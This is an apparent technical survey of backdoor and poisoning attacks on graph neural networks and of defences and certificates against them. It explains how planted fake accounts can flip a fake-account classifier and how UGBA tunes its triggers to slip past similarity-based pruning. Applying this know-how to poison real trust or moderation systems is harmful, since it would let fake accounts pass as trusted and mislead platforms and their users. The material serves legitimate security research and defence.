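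$$\text{score} = \text{own value} + 2 \times \text{friends' mean} - 0.8 + 2 \times \text{friends' mean pattern}.$$

The attacker links one planted account to the newcomer. It carries the pattern at value 1 and otherwise matches the friends' average, so the first three terms still add up to −0.2. With $n$ genuine friends, the mean pattern is $1/(n+1)$:

$$\text{score} = -0.2 + \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With three genuine friends, the score rises from −0.2 to 0.3 and the label flips to "trusted". The label does not change with 99 genuine friends, because the score rises only to −0.18. It flips only when there are eight or fewer.

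The weight of 2 on the pattern is an assumption, but experiments support the idea that poisoning adds a good deal to what the trigger does alone. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which studies models that label whole graphs instead of nodes, reports success rates on three datasets. The rates were 40%, 19% and 25% with no trigger anywhere, 51%, 24% and 52% with the trigger only in the test graphs, and 78%, 82% and 75% with the trigger in the training graphs too.

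In this model, new nodes with a low degree (few links) are more exposed because they have few genuine friends to dilute the planted one. A bare profile could protect them, since it may leave a new account's score far below the threshold. From a starting score of −0.7, the same planted friend lifts an account with three friends only to −0.2. A platform could also protect them by adding neighbours of its own. LinkedIn's artificial links, about 50 for a poorly connected member, would hold the score of the account with three friends to about −0.16 if the model averaged all its neighbours equally.

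How much genuine neighbours dilute a backdoor trigger also depends on how the model combines neighbours' features. With GraphSAGE's max-pooling, one planted neighbour can pass on the full trigger pattern regardless of how many genuine neighbours the node has. Models that sum their neighbours' features have the same weakness.

The GCN falls in between, because its average is not a plain mean. It weights each neighbour by

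$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\, \tilde d_v}},$$

where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. A planted account whose only link is to the target gets a weight of 0.32 when the target has three genuine friends and 0.07 when it has 99. Its influence falls by a factor of 4.5, compared with 25 under a plain mean. The formula also favours obscure accounts over popular ones. A genuine friend with 199 links gets a tenth of the planted account's weight.

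### What sampling does to the arithmetic

GraphSAGE usually uses a random sample of neighbours. Suppose it draws five, and every genuine friend has the same value of 0.2. For the account with 99 genuine friends, the sample includes the planted one 5% of the time. When it does, the mean pattern is 1/5, the score jumps to 0.2 and the label flips. The average shift is still 0.02, but it now comes from occasional shifts large enough to flip the label, rather than a small shift every time. If the platform drew a fresh sample every day, it would have about a 51% chance of mislabelling the account at least once in two weeks.

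Sampling helps the account with three friends a little. The algorithm draws five times with replacement from four neighbours and misses the planted one about 24% of the time, so the label flips in about 76% of cases instead of always. Larger samples bring both cases closer to the full average. With 25 draws, for example, one appearance of the planted friend moves the popular account's score by only 0.08.

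Permanently removing a graph's less important links, called sparsification, can be worse than sampling the graph. In *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor*, Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues (2024) tested three backdoor attacks in the inductive setting on graphs shrunk to save computation. Sparsification sometimes raised ASR by about 10% to 20%. It can cut a trigger off from its target, but it can also remove the genuine neighbours that would have diluted the trigger.

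### Stronger triggers

An attacker doesn't have to accept dilution. If $k$ planted neighbours each carry the pattern at value $m$, and the model has learned a weight $w$ for it, the shift is

$$\frac{w\,k\,m}{n+k}.$$

The attacker could flip the account with 99 genuine friends by linking 12 planted accounts to it. One planted account would be enough if its pattern value were above 10, or if training had produced a weight above 20. Platforms can limit the pattern value $m$ by restricting features to a fixed range, but the number of planted accounts $k$ and the weight $w$ are harder to control.

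The measurements are consistent with the theory. In *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026), which attacks large pre-trained graph models, ASR rose on two citation networks as the trigger grew from one node to 15. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024), ASR on the image network Flickr rose as the number of poisoned nodes went from 40 to 200, as expected if more examples teach the model a larger $w$. However, trigger size is not quite the same as $k$, because many attacks attach the whole trigger through a single link. The other trigger nodes then reach the target only through the attached one, in later rounds of message passing.

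Low degree therefore makes an account easier to attack in this model, but high degree doesn't make it safe. The calculation also doesn't account for how noticeable the attack is. A dozen unfamiliar new friends might go unnoticed on a popular account but stand out on an account with only three friends.

### What the measurements say about degree

Backdoor papers usually report one ASR averaged over all targets, so there is little direct evidence on how node degree affects attack success. The closest comes from Zhu and colleagues, who examined which attacked nodes were classified as the target class and found that low-degree nodes were more vulnerable. Merging groups of similar nodes before training reduced this vulnerability, but sparsification did not.

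Related attacks show a clearer pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) targeted every node of the Cora citation network in turn and let the attacker change as many links as the target had, plus three. Low-degree nodes were easier to misclassify, even though the attacker could change more links for high-degree targets. The method still succeeded on 77.89% of nodes, including some with high degree, compared with 33.64% for random changes.

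*Cluster Attack* (2021) is closer to the toy model because it adds fake nodes. When limited to four fake nodes and ten links, it generally succeeded less often against victim nodes with more neighbours, and the paper gives dilution as a likely reason. But it attacks an already trained model at test time. Neither study involves a learned trigger, so both support the arithmetic of dilution but don't show how large the effect is for a backdoor.

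*A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) copies its trigger features from an existing node and finds that the degree of that node makes little difference. The study does not vary the target's degree, so this result has no bearing on dilution.

### How memorising the graph can fake robustness

Whether the test nodes were in the training graph also matters for judging defences. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that a defence can look perfect in the transductive setting without having learned anything useful. Their argument concerns evasion attacks that change links.

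Let $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ be the number of test nodes that the model gets wrong on the clean graph $G$. Let $\mathcal{B}(G)$ be the set of altered graphs that the attacker's budget allows. The number of errors under the worst attack is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta) = \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{test}} \ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

In the transductive setting, the defender has all of $G$, including the test nodes, at training time and can store a copy. Given an altered graph $\tilde G$, the defended model $\tilde f_\theta$ discards it and predicts from the stored copy, so $\tilde f_\theta(\tilde G) = f_\theta(G)$.

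*Proposition 1.* The defended model is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy. Even under the worst attack, it makes exactly as many errors as the original model makes on the clean graph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde f_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta).$$

*Proposition 2.* Suppose $\theta^*$ minimises errors on the clean graph, and the clean graph is itself one of the graphs in $\mathcal{B}(G)$. Then adding the stored copy to $f_{\theta^*}$ gives an optimal solution to the problem that adversarial training tries to solve:

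$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde f_\theta) \le \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta).$$

Adversarial training means training on graphs altered to cause as many errors as possible. The second proposition holds because no model can make fewer errors under the worst attack than on the clean graph, and none makes fewer on the clean graph than $f_{\theta^*}$. Predicting from the stored copy gives exactly as many errors as $f_{\theta^*}$ makes on the clean graph, whatever the attacker does.

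Nobody would deploy this defence, because it also ignores every genuine change, but testing in the transductive setting does not distinguish it from a good one. The defence fails in the inductive setting, where the loss is an expectation over new nodes and their links. The stored copy does not contain these, so neither proposition holds.

Gosch and colleagues then checked whether something similar explained published gains. Earlier work had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for all unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. In the transductive setting the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model trains on labels predicted for them from the clean graph. The researchers tested the two methods separately and together, using a GCN on Cora and an attack on 10% of the links. Self-training accounted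 for most of the gain. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness.

GPRGNN, a more flexible model, learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. After it was trained against very strong attacks, its accuracy on Cora barely changed when the links were severely altered. It had learned to behave like a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores links, and had memorised which features went with which predicted label.

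Adversarial training held up well in a fair test, which kept the test nodes out of training. An adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 73.7% accuracy on the Citeseer citation network and 70.1% after an attack on 25% of the links, while an ordinary GCN fell from 72.0% to 45.3%. Later work has also adopted this inductive protocol, including *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025). *EvA* notes that even under this protocol, a defender who remembers the training graph could undo changes to links between two nodes seen in training. Its own attack targets the links of the nodes under attack.

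On most datasets in that inductive test, however, the attacker could change at most half of a node's links, rounded down, so a node with three links could have one changed and a node with one link could have none. This limit is sensible for studying evasion without rewiring whole neighbourhoods, but it exempts the least connected accounts from direct attack, including newcomers with only one link. A backdoor attacker who can add a fake friend does not face this limit.

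### When the stored graph is already poisoned

Gosch and colleagues don't address how far the memorisation argument applies to backdoors, so what follows is an inference from their propositions.

In a backdoor attack, the defender never has the clean graph and stores only the poisoned graph $G_P$, which contains triggers and false labels. Training on $G_P$ gives poisoned weights $\theta_P$, and the defended model then uses $f_{\theta_P}(G_P)$ to answer every query.

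If the attacker attaches a trigger to an old account after training, the trigger has no effect because the stored copy doesn't contain it. ASR falls to the share of these accounts that the poisoned model would have put in the target class anyway. In a transductive experiment, this would look like a successful defence even though the backdoor is still in the weights. But if the target was already in the graph, the attacker could have attached the trigger before training. The stored copy would then preserve the trigger, and memorisation would make the attack permanent.

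Proposition 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. The defended model's predictions are stable against later changes, but they may be the ones the attacker wanted. Proposition 2 fails because it assumes weights that minimise errors on the clean graph, and poisoning is designed to prevent training from finding such weights.

The stored copy of the graph has no record of a new account, so the platform must either use the links the account arrives with, including any trigger, or ignore its links entirely. A defender could freeze the links between old accounts, but this would miss their new friendships and still leave every new account exposed. A backdoor defence tested only on nodes from the training graph may succeed because it has stored those nodes' links. An inductive test, which uses nodes absent from the training graph, rules out that explanation.

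### Certificates

Experiments can only show that a defence resists the attacks tested. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction for a given node. Researchers summarise certificates with certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

The 2024 paper that notes the hardness of two-level problems also contains the first such certificate for GNNs against backdoors, called QPCert. It works by turning the nested problem into one that standard software can handle:

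1. A very wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that compares each node with the labelled ones. The similarities between nodes form a matrix $Q$, which depends on the features, the links and the network's design.
2. If the attacker can change each feature only by a limited amount, every entry of $Q$ stays between two computable bounds.
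3. The best weights for an SVM satisfy a known set of equations. Those equations replace the inner training problem.
4. The result is a single linear problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

The solver then looks for the attack that most reduces

$$\text{sign}(\hat p_t) \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, \alpha_i\, \tilde Q_{ti},$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the clean prediction for test node $t$, $\tilde Q$ is the altered matrix, and $y_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the label and learned weight of training node $i$. If the minimum is above zero, no allowed poisoning can flip the prediction. The proof is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for wide enough finite ones.

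QPCert suits the inductive setting unusually well. In its backdoor tests, Gosch and colleagues removed the test node from the graph during training, added it afterwards, and let the attacker control its features too. Most GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP, so using links helped. GraphSAGE and GIN, another GNN design, did worst, and the researchers note that the versions they tested both sum over neighbours. That fits the toy model, in which a sum doesn't dilute a planted signal, but another possible explanation is that the certificate may be looser for some designs.

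In their experiments on synthetic graphs, higher degree raised certified accuracy against small feature changes but lowered it against large ones. A plausible explanation is that extra neighbours dilute small changes but give large ones more routes to the target.

QPCert's main limitation is that it covers only changes to features. The planted friend in the running example is a new node with a new link, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. Computation is another obstacle, because with $m$ labelled nodes the problem has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, or 541 for 20 labels and about a million for 1,000. A related method for flipped labels, in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), reaches a similar limit at graphs of two or three thousand nodes.

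### Certificates by majority vote

Other certificates avoid analysing training. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) use a hash function to split the graph into many subgraphs, train a separate classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. If 40 out of 50 vote "fake" and 10 vote "trusted", an attacker has to change the votes of more than about 15 classifiers to change the result. One version of the method, PGNNCert, puts all of an account's outgoing links in the same subgraph, so a planted account affects only one classifier however many links it has.

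Li and colleagues report guarantees against up to 25 added or altered nodes, with accuracy usually within five percentage points of a normal GNN. The limit is 25 because the method combines votes from 50 subgraphs, and an attacker who controls half the votes can always decide the result.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the guarantees against changed links are empty. On the datasets they compared, PGNNCert's certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy of an MLP, which nobody can attack through links because it doesn't use them. This objection is strong, and it probably also applies to planted accounts without labels, because an MLP trained only on labelled nodes ignores those too.

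The vote loses accuracy because each classifier's share of the data is sparse. When the training labels of the citation network Cora-ML were split among 80 classifiers, the vote's accuracy was close to 40%, against about 79% for a single GCN. ST-GPA, a 2026 method, lets each classifier add predicted labels and artificial links to its own share, which brings accuracy back to roughly 70–80%, with guarantees well above the MLP baseline. However, it relies on homophily, and on synthetic graphs it began to help only when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class. On small graphs, Gosch and colleagues could certify almost nothing against an attacker who changes both labels and links.

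| Certificate | Changes covered | Largest graph with reported guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| QPCert | Limited changes to features, in training and at the test node | About 4,700 nodes, 20 of them labelled |
| PGNNCert | Nodes, links and features in training, but not labels | 19,717 nodes |
| ST-GPA, labels | Flipped training labels | 169,343 nodes |
| ST-GPA, links | Added or removed links in training | 19,717 nodes |

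In this table, only QPCert was designed to cover a trigger that appears at test time. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions a provable defence against backdoors in federated learning, where several parties train a model together, but the defence applies to models that label whole graphs.

The budgets are also small compared with those of published attacks. On Cora, Dai and colleagues poisoned ten nodes with triggers of up to three nodes each, adding up to 30 planted nodes and ten false labels before training. PGNNCert's guarantee covers at most 25 planted nodes and does not cover false labels. ST-GPA covers labels and links but assumes that the nodes and their features are genuine. On ogbn-arxiv, the attack by Dai and colleagues used 160 poisoned nodes and up to 480 planted ones.

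## Early attack experiments: planted triggers tested on unseen nodes

Dai and colleagues' 2023 attack, UGBA ("unnoticeable graph backdoor attack"), focuses on new nodes in a growing network. Their example is TikTok, which keeps adding users and predicts their labels with a model it has already trained. Two earlier designs, both from 2020, did not deal with new nodes. One attacked models that label whole graphs, and the other attacked nodes already in the training graph.

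### Random patterns of links

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, four researchers at Duke University tested a backdoor attack on tasks that included detecting fake Twitter accounts. They represented each of 1,481 users as a graph of the user, their followers and the accounts they followed, with about 63 nodes on average. A GNN then labelled the whole graph "fake" or "genuine". Later papers call the attack SBA, for subgraph-based backdoor attack.

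The trigger is a random pattern of links among 13 accounts, in which each pair is linked with probability 0.8. The attacker picks 13 accounts in a graph at random and replaces the links among them with this pattern. The researchers did this to 5% of the training graphs and labelled those graphs "genuine". The trained model then classified as genuine 82% of the triggered graphs whose true label was "fake". Its accuracy on clean graphs was 69%, compared with 71% without the attack.

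The researchers chose a random pattern because a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else would be easy to search for. Patterns that imitate natural networks were harder to find but also less successful, and the researchers suspect this was because the model couldn't tell them apart from ordinary friendships. A distinctive trigger is easy to learn but also easy to spot, and later designs are mostly attempts to avoid this tradeoff.

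The attack still succeeded 81% of the time when the researchers drew a new random pattern for every graph, almost the same rate as before, so the model didn't need to learn one exact pattern. The pattern's position mattered much more. The attack succeeded only 28% of the time when the researchers placed the pattern on the most densely connected accounts instead of random ones.

### A different trigger for every input

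In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed pattern with a generator, a neural network that designs a trigger for each graph. In their attack, GTA (graph trojaning attack), the attacker publishes a pre-trained GNN with altered weights instead of changing the victim's training data. The victim downloads the GNN, adds a classifier and fine-tunes the result.

GTA replaces part of a graph with a trigger built by a generator. The generator encodes each node in that part together with its surroundings, then determines which of these nodes are linked and what features they have. Training alternates between an update that keeps the GNN's representations of clean graphs close to their original values and one that adjusts the generator so that triggered graphs get representations like those of the target class.

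Xi and colleagues also built a version for node classification, with the attack loss

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \in N_K(g)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(v;\, G \ominus g \oplus g_t),\; y_t\big).$$

Here $g$ is a part of the graph $G$ that the attacker chooses, and $G \ominus g \oplus g_t$ is $G$ with $g$ replaced by the trigger $g_t$. $N_K(g)$ contains the nodes within $K$ steps of $g$, where $K$ is the number of rounds of message passing. Minimising this loss pushes all of these nodes into the target class.

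The same $G$ appears in training and in testing, so the attack is transductive. Its targets are old nodes that happen to be near the trigger. (Xi and colleagues do use the word "inductive", but for tasks that label whole graphs.)

Xi and colleagues tested tailored triggers on a network of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions and another of 12,539 Facebook pages, with labels for 20% of the nodes. The triggers succeeded 89.7% of the time on Bitcoin, compared with 68.6% for the better of two attacks that used one trigger everywhere. On Facebook the figures were 69.1% and 59.6%. Accuracy on the other unlabelled nodes fell by 0.9 percentage points on Bitcoin and 2.4 on Facebook. Xi and colleagues think tailoring helps because neighbourhoods within large graphs vary so much.

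### The older designs on unseen nodes

To compare these attacks on new nodes, Dai and colleagues had to rebuild them. Their version of SBA attaches the same three-node random subgraph to every poisoned node. One variant, SBA-Samp, samples the planted nodes' features from the training graph, and the other, SBA-Gen, draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features. Their version of GTA keeps a generator but poisons training data instead of publishing a model. The results are therefore better evidence about the trigger designs than about the original attacks.

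The first experiment varied the number of poisoned nodes in the citation network ogbn-arxiv, with GraphSAGE as the victim model. The figures are attack success rates (ASR), in per cent.

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 37.4 |
| 240 | 1.7 | 18.1 | 62.4 |
| 400 | 10.8 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| 800 | 34.5 | 54.3 | 82.7 |
| 2,400 | 75.5 | 85.9 | 94.8 |

The SBA-Samp column is good evidence that poisoning creates the backdoor. Nobody optimised this trigger to fool a model, and with 80 poisoned nodes it does practically nothing. Only the number of poisoned examples changes from row to row, and that is enough to take ASR to 75.5%. (The exact values are less reliable. A second table in the same paper gives 61.0% and 70.8% for the two SBA variants at 2,400 nodes, apparently in the same setting.)

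*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) attributes SBA's low success rates to the randomness of its triggers, but in the Twitter experiment random patterns worked better than natural-looking ones. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Thirteen rewired accounts make up a fifth of an average Twitter graph, whereas three planted nodes with unremarkable features are a weak signal in a citation network, and the model needs many examples to learn it.

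Poisoning thousands of nodes increases the risk of detection. Dai and colleagues also showed that a defender could remove most of these triggers with a simple rule. The rule exploits homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar. It works because the older attacks do nothing to make their planted nodes resemble the nodes they attach to. The rule measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The Prune defence deletes the 10% of links with the lowest cosine similarity. Prune+LD (label discarding) also discards the labels of the nodes at either end of those links, since some may be false.

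At 2,400 poisoned nodes, Prune cut GTA's attack success rate (ASR) from 94.8% to 1.4%, and Prune+LD cut it to 0.04%. SBA-Gen's ASR stayed higher, at 31.2% under Prune and 15.3% under Prune+LD. A plausible reason is that SBA-Gen's features at least follow the statistics of real nodes, while GTA's generator optimises only for the attack.

On clean graphs, Prune lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2% on ogbn-arxiv and by about three points on two of the other three datasets, though Dai and colleagues describe the loss as negligible. Oddly, pruned graphs that contained an SBA or GTA attack often gave higher clean accuracy than the pruned clean graph, and Dai and colleagues don't explain why.

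### What UGBA assumes about the attacker

UGBA's attacker has the training data but doesn't know the design of the platform's GNN, and can poison only a limited number of nodes. The attacker doesn't edit the profiles of existing users or the links between them, because Dai and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control those accounts.

The whole method depends on the attacker having the training data, which is a demanding assumption. The attacker uses the data to train a surrogate model, in this case a two-layer GCN, and designs the triggers against it. In theory, the poisoned nodes and the triggers should be optimized jointly. UGBA splits this problem into two steps, first choosing the nodes and then training a trigger generator.

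### Choosing the poisoned nodes

GTA and SBA poison random nodes. Dai and colleagues argue that this wastes the attack budget, because several of the nodes may come from one cluster and the model would learn the same thing from each. If the model instead learns to misclassify typical nodes whenever they carry a trigger, it will probably also misclassify similar nodes that carry one.

UGBA therefore starts by training a GCN on the clean graph to get a representation $\mathbf{h}_i$ of each node. Then it takes the unlabelled nodes and, within each predicted class except the target class, groups them with K-means, a standard clustering method. Every node gets the score

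$$m(v_i) = \lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_c$ is the centre of the node's cluster, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of links, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures how untypical the node is. The second is there because a false label on a well-connected node affects predictions for many neighbours, and the loss of accuracy could give the attack away. UGBA divides the budget evenly among the clusters. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes, 160 poisoned nodes come to about four per class.

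This reasoning favours nodes for which both terms are small, so the attacker should select nodes with low scores. Yet Dai and colleagues write that they select the nodes with the "highest scores". Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a cluster contains a typical node at distance 0.1 with three links and an outlier at distance 0.9 with 40 links. The typical node scores 0.13 and the outlier scores 1.30, so choosing the highest score would select the outlier.

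The wording is probably a slip, though it appears in the main text, in the description of the algorithm and in the conference version by Dai and colleagues. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024) borrows the score, gives the same argument for choosing typical nodes with few links, and also selects the nodes with the highest scores. The README file that Dai and colleagues published with their code doesn't describe the ranking, but it mentions a folder with the selected nodes for each dataset, so a reader could measure whether those nodes are typical.

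### Designing the triggers

The second part of UGBA is the generator, a small MLP that takes a node's features $\mathbf{x}_i$ and outputs a trigger for that node:

$$r_i = \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}_i), \qquad F_i = W_1 r_i, \qquad B_i = W_2 r_i .$$

Here $r_i$ is an intermediate vector, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices that the generator learns. The planted nodes get their features from $F_i$, while $B_i$ determines which of them link to each other. A link either exists or doesn't, so UGBA converts the entries of $B_i$ to zeros and ones.

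This design suits the inductive setting because the generator, like GraphSAGE, applies the same weights to every node, including new ones. For a new node, it needs only that node's own features, with no retraining or search, and takes 0.0017 seconds per target on average. Generators of this kind have since become the usual choice for node-level attacks, according to *Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

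The third part of UGBA is a constraint that keeps the trigger consistent with homophily. Let $E_B^i$ be the links that the attack adds at node $v_i$, both inside the trigger and between the trigger and the node. Dai and colleagues want the two ends of every such link to have a cosine similarity of at least $T$, and they build this into training as a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V}\; \sum_{(v_j, v_k) \in E_B^i} \max\big(0,\; T - \text{sim}(v_j, v_k)\big).$$

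With $T = 0.8$, a link between nodes of similarity 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.3, and a link of similarity 0.85 adds none. Making a planted node an exact copy of its target therefore lowers the penalty no further than a similarity of 0.8 does. Above that threshold, the generator can still vary the trigger to make it effective.

The full objective combines the penalty with two other losses:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\; \mathcal{L}_g(\theta_s^*, \theta_g) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_s^* = \arg\min_{\theta_s} \mathcal{L}_s(\theta_s, \theta_g).$$

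$\theta_g$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of the generator and the surrogate. $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the surrogate's ordinary training loss on the poisoned graph. It keeps the surrogate close to what the platform will end up with, a model that is accurate on clean nodes and has learned the trigger. $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the attack loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_g = \sum_{v_i \in V} \ell\big(f_s(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big),$$

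which is low when the surrogate $f_s$ assigns triggered nodes to the target class. The sum covers every node in the training graph, because these nodes stand in for the future targets. The number $\beta$ decides how much effectiveness the attacker will give up for similarity.

"Unnoticeable" has a narrow meaning here. The constraint compares only the features of two linked nodes, so a trigger can still look strange in other ways.

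### How the test works

Dai and colleagues used four datasets. Cora (2,708 nodes), Pubmed (19,717) and ogbn-arxiv (169,343) are citation networks, and Flickr (89,250) links images that share properties. Before any poisoning, they removed a random 20% of the nodes, then used half of the removed nodes as targets and half as clean test nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, each group has about 17,000 nodes.

The targets are missing while the attacker selects nodes and trains the generator, so a high ASR can't come from fitting the trigger to a particular target. It also can't come from the victim model memorising the targets' neighbourhoods, because the model never trained on them. A successful attack therefore shows that the trigger works on nodes that neither the attacker nor the model has seen. However, these nodes are masked at random, so they resemble the ones that stayed in the graph.

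The experiments also test whether an attack transfers between architectures. Every attack uses a two-layer GCN as its surrogate, while the victim is a GCN, a GraphSAGE model or a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The main figures are averages of 15 runs, five for each kind of victim. Triggers have at most three nodes, and the budget is 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on ogbn-arxiv.

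Dai and colleagues stress that the last of these is small, at 160 of 169,343 nodes, or less than 0.1%. But a GNN learns labels only from labelled nodes, which make up 10% of the nodes in this experiment. The 160 false labels equal about 1% of the genuine ones, and the ten on Cora equal about 4%. An engineer would therefore be more likely to find a false label by auditing labels than by auditing accounts.

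### Results with and without pruning

On ogbn-arxiv with no defence, the attack success rate was 96.59% for UGBA, 75.01% for GTA and 0.65% for SBA-Samp. Models trained on the clean graph had a clean accuracy of 65.50%. UGBA reduced this to 64.10%, which is about 240 more errors among the clean test nodes, while GTA left it almost unchanged at 65.54%. UGBA is therefore slightly easier to detect by this measure, but an engineer with no clean model for comparison would probably not notice either attack.

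The table gives ASR in per cent for all four datasets.

| Dataset | Defence | SBA-Samp | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 34.94 | 90.25 | 96.95 |
| | Prune | 16.70 | 17.63 | 98.89 |
| | Prune+LD | 15.87 | 18.35 | 95.30 |
| Pubmed | None | 30.43 | 86.64 | 92.27 |
| | Prune | 22.10 | 28.10 | 92.87 |
| | Prune+LD | 21.56 | 22.00 | 93.06 |
| Flickr | None | 0.00 | 88.64 | 97.43 |
| | Prune | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.34 |
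| | Prune+LD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 96.81 |
| ogbn-arxiv | None | 0.65 | 75.01 | 96.59 |
| | Prune | 0.03 | 0.01 | 93.07 |
| | Prune+LD | 0.16 | 0.03 | 90.95 |

Without a defence, UGBA's lead over GTA is less general than the averages suggest. On Cora, GTA matched it against the GCN (98.9% to 98.8%) and beat it against GraphSAGE (99.5% to 92.7%). GTA's average is lower only because it was erratic against GAT, at 72.3% with a spread of ±27.7. Flickr shows the same pattern. On ogbn-arxiv, though, UGBA won against all three victims, and the gap was widest against GraphSAGE, at 91.0% to 55.5%. (On Pubmed, the separate results for the three victims average 92.2% for GTA and 97.4% for UGBA, not the 86.64% and 92.27% in the summary. The lead is about five points either way.)

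The attacks differ much more under pruning. Pruning stopped GTA on Flickr and ogbn-arxiv, while UGBA's average success rate stayed above 90% on every dataset. UGBA did somewhat worse against some individual models, falling to 84.6% against GraphSAGE with Prune+LD on ogbn-arxiv and to 72.2% against GAT with Prune on Flickr, where the runs again varied widely.

GTA's attack success rate (ASR) didn't fall to zero on Cora and Pubmed, probably because of how Dai and colleagues count successes. They measure ASR as the share of all target nodes that the model puts in class 0, the target class in every experiment. Unlike the Duke researchers, they don't describe leaving out nodes that already belong in that class. With Prune+LD, SBA-Samp and GTA both level off at about 22% on Pubmed and between 16% and 18% on Cora. Two such different attacks are unlikely to level off at the same rates by chance,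 so the remaining successes are probably nodes that the model would have put in class 0 anyway.

If a share $b$ of the targets would get the label without any attack, and the trigger never pushes a node out of the class, the attack's success rate on the remaining nodes is

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}.$$

For UGBA on Pubmed with Prune+LD, the baseline $b$ is about 0.22 and ASR is 0.93, so the corrected rate $s$ is about 0.91. The correction matters much more for weak attacks such as SBA-Samp, whose rate on Pubmed falls from 30.43% to about 11%. On ogbn-arxiv and Flickr, the baseline is close to zero, so the published figures can be used unchanged.

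The pruning results show that Prune fails against an attacker who prepares for it. UGBA's penalty uses cosine similarity, the same quantity that Prune checks. When Dai and colleagues varied $T$, UGBA needed a value above 0.2 on Pubmed and above 0.8 on ogbn-arxiv to get past Prune+LD, and these are about the cut-offs that Prune used. They explain that ogbn-arxiv needs a higher $T$ because its genuine links have higher similarity, which is also why Prune's cut-off is higher there. A defender who checked another property of the planted nodes might have done better.

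Both GTA and UGBA have stayed in use as benchmarks. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) still includes them among its four test attacks.

### Which parts of UGBA matter

Dai and colleagues removed UGBA's parts one at a time and repeated the test on Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv. With random poisoned nodes instead of selected ones, ASR was lower and varied considerably more between runs. Without the similarity penalty, the attack did far worse against Prune+LD. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact values.

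The first result supports selecting nodes by cluster and score over selecting them at random. It can't confirm that this works because typical nodes make the best examples, since the selected nodes may not be typical. Comparing UGBA with GBAST, a 2021 attack that picks nodes with many links and a central position in the network, can't confirm that explanation either. GBAST reached 55.1% on Pubmed against a GCN and UGBA reached 96.3%, but the two attacks also use different triggers.

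The attack did not need a large trigger. On ogbn-arxiv without a defence, the ASR rose from 83.0% with one planted node to 98.9% with two. Adding more nodes did not raise it further, and with five it was 97.8%. Under Prune+LD, the ASR rose from 65.2% with one node to 94.0% with two, then fell to 89.0% with five. Larger triggers may do worse here because the generator has more links to keep above the similarity threshold. In the running example, an attacker would need only one or two fake friends per target, at least where the graph and its labels resemble a citation network's.

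### Comparison with attacks at test time only

An attacker who can add fake accounts might not need to poison the training data. *E-SAGE* (2024) defines a graph injection attack as one that adds new nodes to make the model's predictions wrong, while leaving the existing nodes and links unchanged. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with two such attacks, both of which act only after training. TDGIA connects the new nodes at weak points in the graph's structure, then optimises their features. AGIA uses gradients to optimise the new nodes' features and links together.

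The attacked models were a GCN with Prune and two GNNs designed to resist attacks, RobustGCN and GNNGuard. The table shows ASR in per cent.

| Dataset | Victim | UGBA | AGIA | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | GCN with Prune | 99.9 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| | RobustGCN | 99.2 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| | GNNGuard | 99.9 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GCN with Prune | 94.1 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
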